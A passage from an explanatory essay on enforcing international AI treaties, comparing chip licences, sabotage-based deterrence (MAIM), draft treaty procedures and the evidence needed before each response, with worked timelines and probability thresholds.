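The same rule could apply to chips at home. Each chip would store a public key from each state to check that state's signature. It would run at full speed only with a current licence that listed its serial number and carried both signatures. Researchers have proposed similar licences for export controls, signed by one government. If State B suspected a violation, it would stop signing, and the chips would slow down when their licences expired.

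Enforcement would then not require force, a vote or an outside judge. But the licences would have to be short. A monthly licence could outlast a 29-day training run, while a weekly one would expire before the run finished, even on newer chips that needed only 12 days.

Each government could, however, switch off much of the other's AI industry for any reason, including a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan. The threat of retaliation would discourage this, since both states would have the same power, but the state that depended less on AI would have the advantage. China has already objected to alleged kill switches in American chips, and neither state would accept one in its military systems. If each exempted its armed forces, about 8,000 exempt H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. A state might also extract the keys from its chips or use smuggled chips that never needed a licence.

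### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed a harsher kind of enforcement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give a rival lasting dominance, and that the threat of sabotage should deter every state from attempting one. The methods range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They called this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommended clear rules of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more transparency between rivals.

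MAIM has two advantages over the other responses. It needs neither a treaty nor a judge, and a state can act before its rival finishes the model. States could also use sabotage to enforce an agreement they had signed.

Critics doubt that states could see each other's AI work well enough to use sabotage as a deterrent. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that they might miss an important advance in algorithms or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance. In the false-alarm example, a state that sabotaged a site after one flag would hit an honest site 68% of the time. Nuclear deterrence worked during the Cold War despite vague red lines, but it mainly deterred the use of weapons, which would have been unmistakable. A training run looks much like other computing until somebody examines it closely.

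Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, have also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction discouraged a first strike because the victim could retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on striking first, possibly against a state with nuclear weapons. Sabotage may only delay a project, since engineers can restart a run from a saved copy. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which favours sabotage as a last resort, warns that states with their own chips might join the race if they were unsure they could stop a rival's project. Large, declared data centres are the easiest to sabotage and hidden ones the hardest, so a state that feared sabotage would have a reason to declare less.

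### Who judges and who acts in the draft treaties?

Proposals for AI treaties differ on who judges a breach and who responds to it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an agency with a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so eight council members could find the United States or China in breach. The agency's council could then demand more monitoring, order a state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

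The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the council would not have to establish what a run was for. A member state with "credible evidence" of a serious violation could sabotage a project, seize chips or destroy a data centre without waiting for the council, provided that the action was necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions. The target would have promised in advance not to retaliate.

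The council would review the action afterwards, so a ruling that the evidence was poor would come too late to save the data centre. The draft bases the power to act on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many states would deny that training a model is one.

The draft also requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its large chip clusters or destroy them under supervision. If it tried to build superintelligence afterwards, other states could still use force against it. A small state would lose a great deal by leaving on these terms. But if a great power refused to hand over its chips, the others would have to choose between force and acceptance, as they would without a treaty.

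Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder "conditional AI safety treaty". National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine models above it during development. If they judged a model too dangerous, the member states would have to ensure that its developer paused. An international body might conduct inspections to reduce suspicion, but the states would be responsible for enforcing the treaty.

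Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that an institute may be able to examine secret models in depth only if companies in its own country developed them. The American institute would then judge American models, a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones, and each would have to accept the other's results. The British institute has warned that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe, so honest institutes could also disagree. The proposal does not explain what would happen if a government refused to order a pause.

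| Proposal | Who judges? | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A council of 15 states, by majority | Any member state, sometimes before the council has judged |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | Each state, within its own borders |
| Trager and colleagues | An international body that certifies states | Certified states, through trade restrictions |
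| Daley's agreement to warn | Left open | The two states, with consequences agreed in advance |

None of these proposals gives an outside body its own means of using force. They differ more over who judges whether the agreement was broken. Daley points out that no cryptographic protocol can determine whom the states should trust to interpret ambiguous evidence.

### Can a response come before the model is copied?

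The procedure in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is fast by the standards of arms control, but a training run could still finish first. Suppose State B files a complaint and State A takes all five days it has to answer. If the council then takes two days to approve an inspection, State A opens the site a day later, the inspectors need three days, and the council rules the day after that, the process takes 12 days. To get a ruling before the end of a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s, State B would have to complain by day 17. If newer chips shortened the run to 12 days, State B would have to complain as the run began.

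The threshold also makes a timely ruling difficult. A 29-day run does not pass 10^26 operations until its last day, and before then State A can claim that it always intended to stop just short of the limit. Any ruling made in time would therefore have to be about State A's intentions, because it would not yet have passed the limit.

A lower reporting threshold would help. If states had to declare every run before it reached 10^25 operations, an undeclared run on the same chips would be a clear breach after three days. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an even wider margin, requiring states to report runs above 10^22 operations in advance and banning runs above 10^24. But lower thresholds bring many more runs into the system, which causes more false alarms and exposes more secrets.

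Stopping the run after 20 days would still leave State A with a saved model that had completed about 70% of its planned training, and State A could continue training it on other chips. Daley therefore wants evidence from the data centre throughout training and a rapid way to challenge a suspicious run. Encrypting the weights with a key from each state would also prevent State A from using a copy without State B's consent.

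These measures depend on equipment at declared sites. At a hidden site there would be no licence to withhold and no encrypted weights, so State B would have to rely on diplomacy, which might take months, or on sabotage, for which it would need to be very sure of its evidence.

### How much evidence does each response need?

The more a response would hurt an innocent state, the surer State B should be of State A's guilt before using it. Suppose that ignoring a real violation would do 10 units of harm, and that a given response would prevent this harm but do H units of harm if State A was innocent. If q is the probability of guilt, the expected harm is 10q from ignoring the alarm and (1 − q)H from responding. State B should respond when q exceeds H/(H + 10). The table uses illustrative values for H and the same test as before.

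| Response | Harm if State A is innocent | Required probability of guilt | Failed tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and inspect again | 1 | 9% | One |
| Suspend chip sales | 10 | 50% | Two |
| Sabotage a data centre | 190 | 95% | Three |

Automatic penalties need more trust in the evidence than diplomatic ones. After an alarm, a diplomat can ask for an explanation, wait for another test and consider what else was happening at the site. An automatic penalty follows from the first result, so that result has to be reliable enough by itself. If a test caught 90% of cheats, automatically suspending chip sales would make sense only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 20 honest sites. For automatic sabotage, the limit would be about 1 in 400. Anyone who could tamper with the test could also trigger the penalty, so both states would need to trust the equipment as well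 as its error rate.

Diplomacy has the opposite weakness. A government that wants to protect trade or avoid a confrontation can keep asking for more evidence until it is too late to respond, and a state planning to cheat may count on this delay. An automatic penalty is a more believable threat because it doesn't depend on a government's willingness to impose it.

The states could combine automatic responses with government decisions by automating only what they can easily reverse. An alarm might trigger a three-day pause of the flagged cluster and give inspectors access, while a government would still have to decide on sanctions or anything more severe. The operator of an honest site would lose three days' work after each false alarm, and the agreement could provide compensation.
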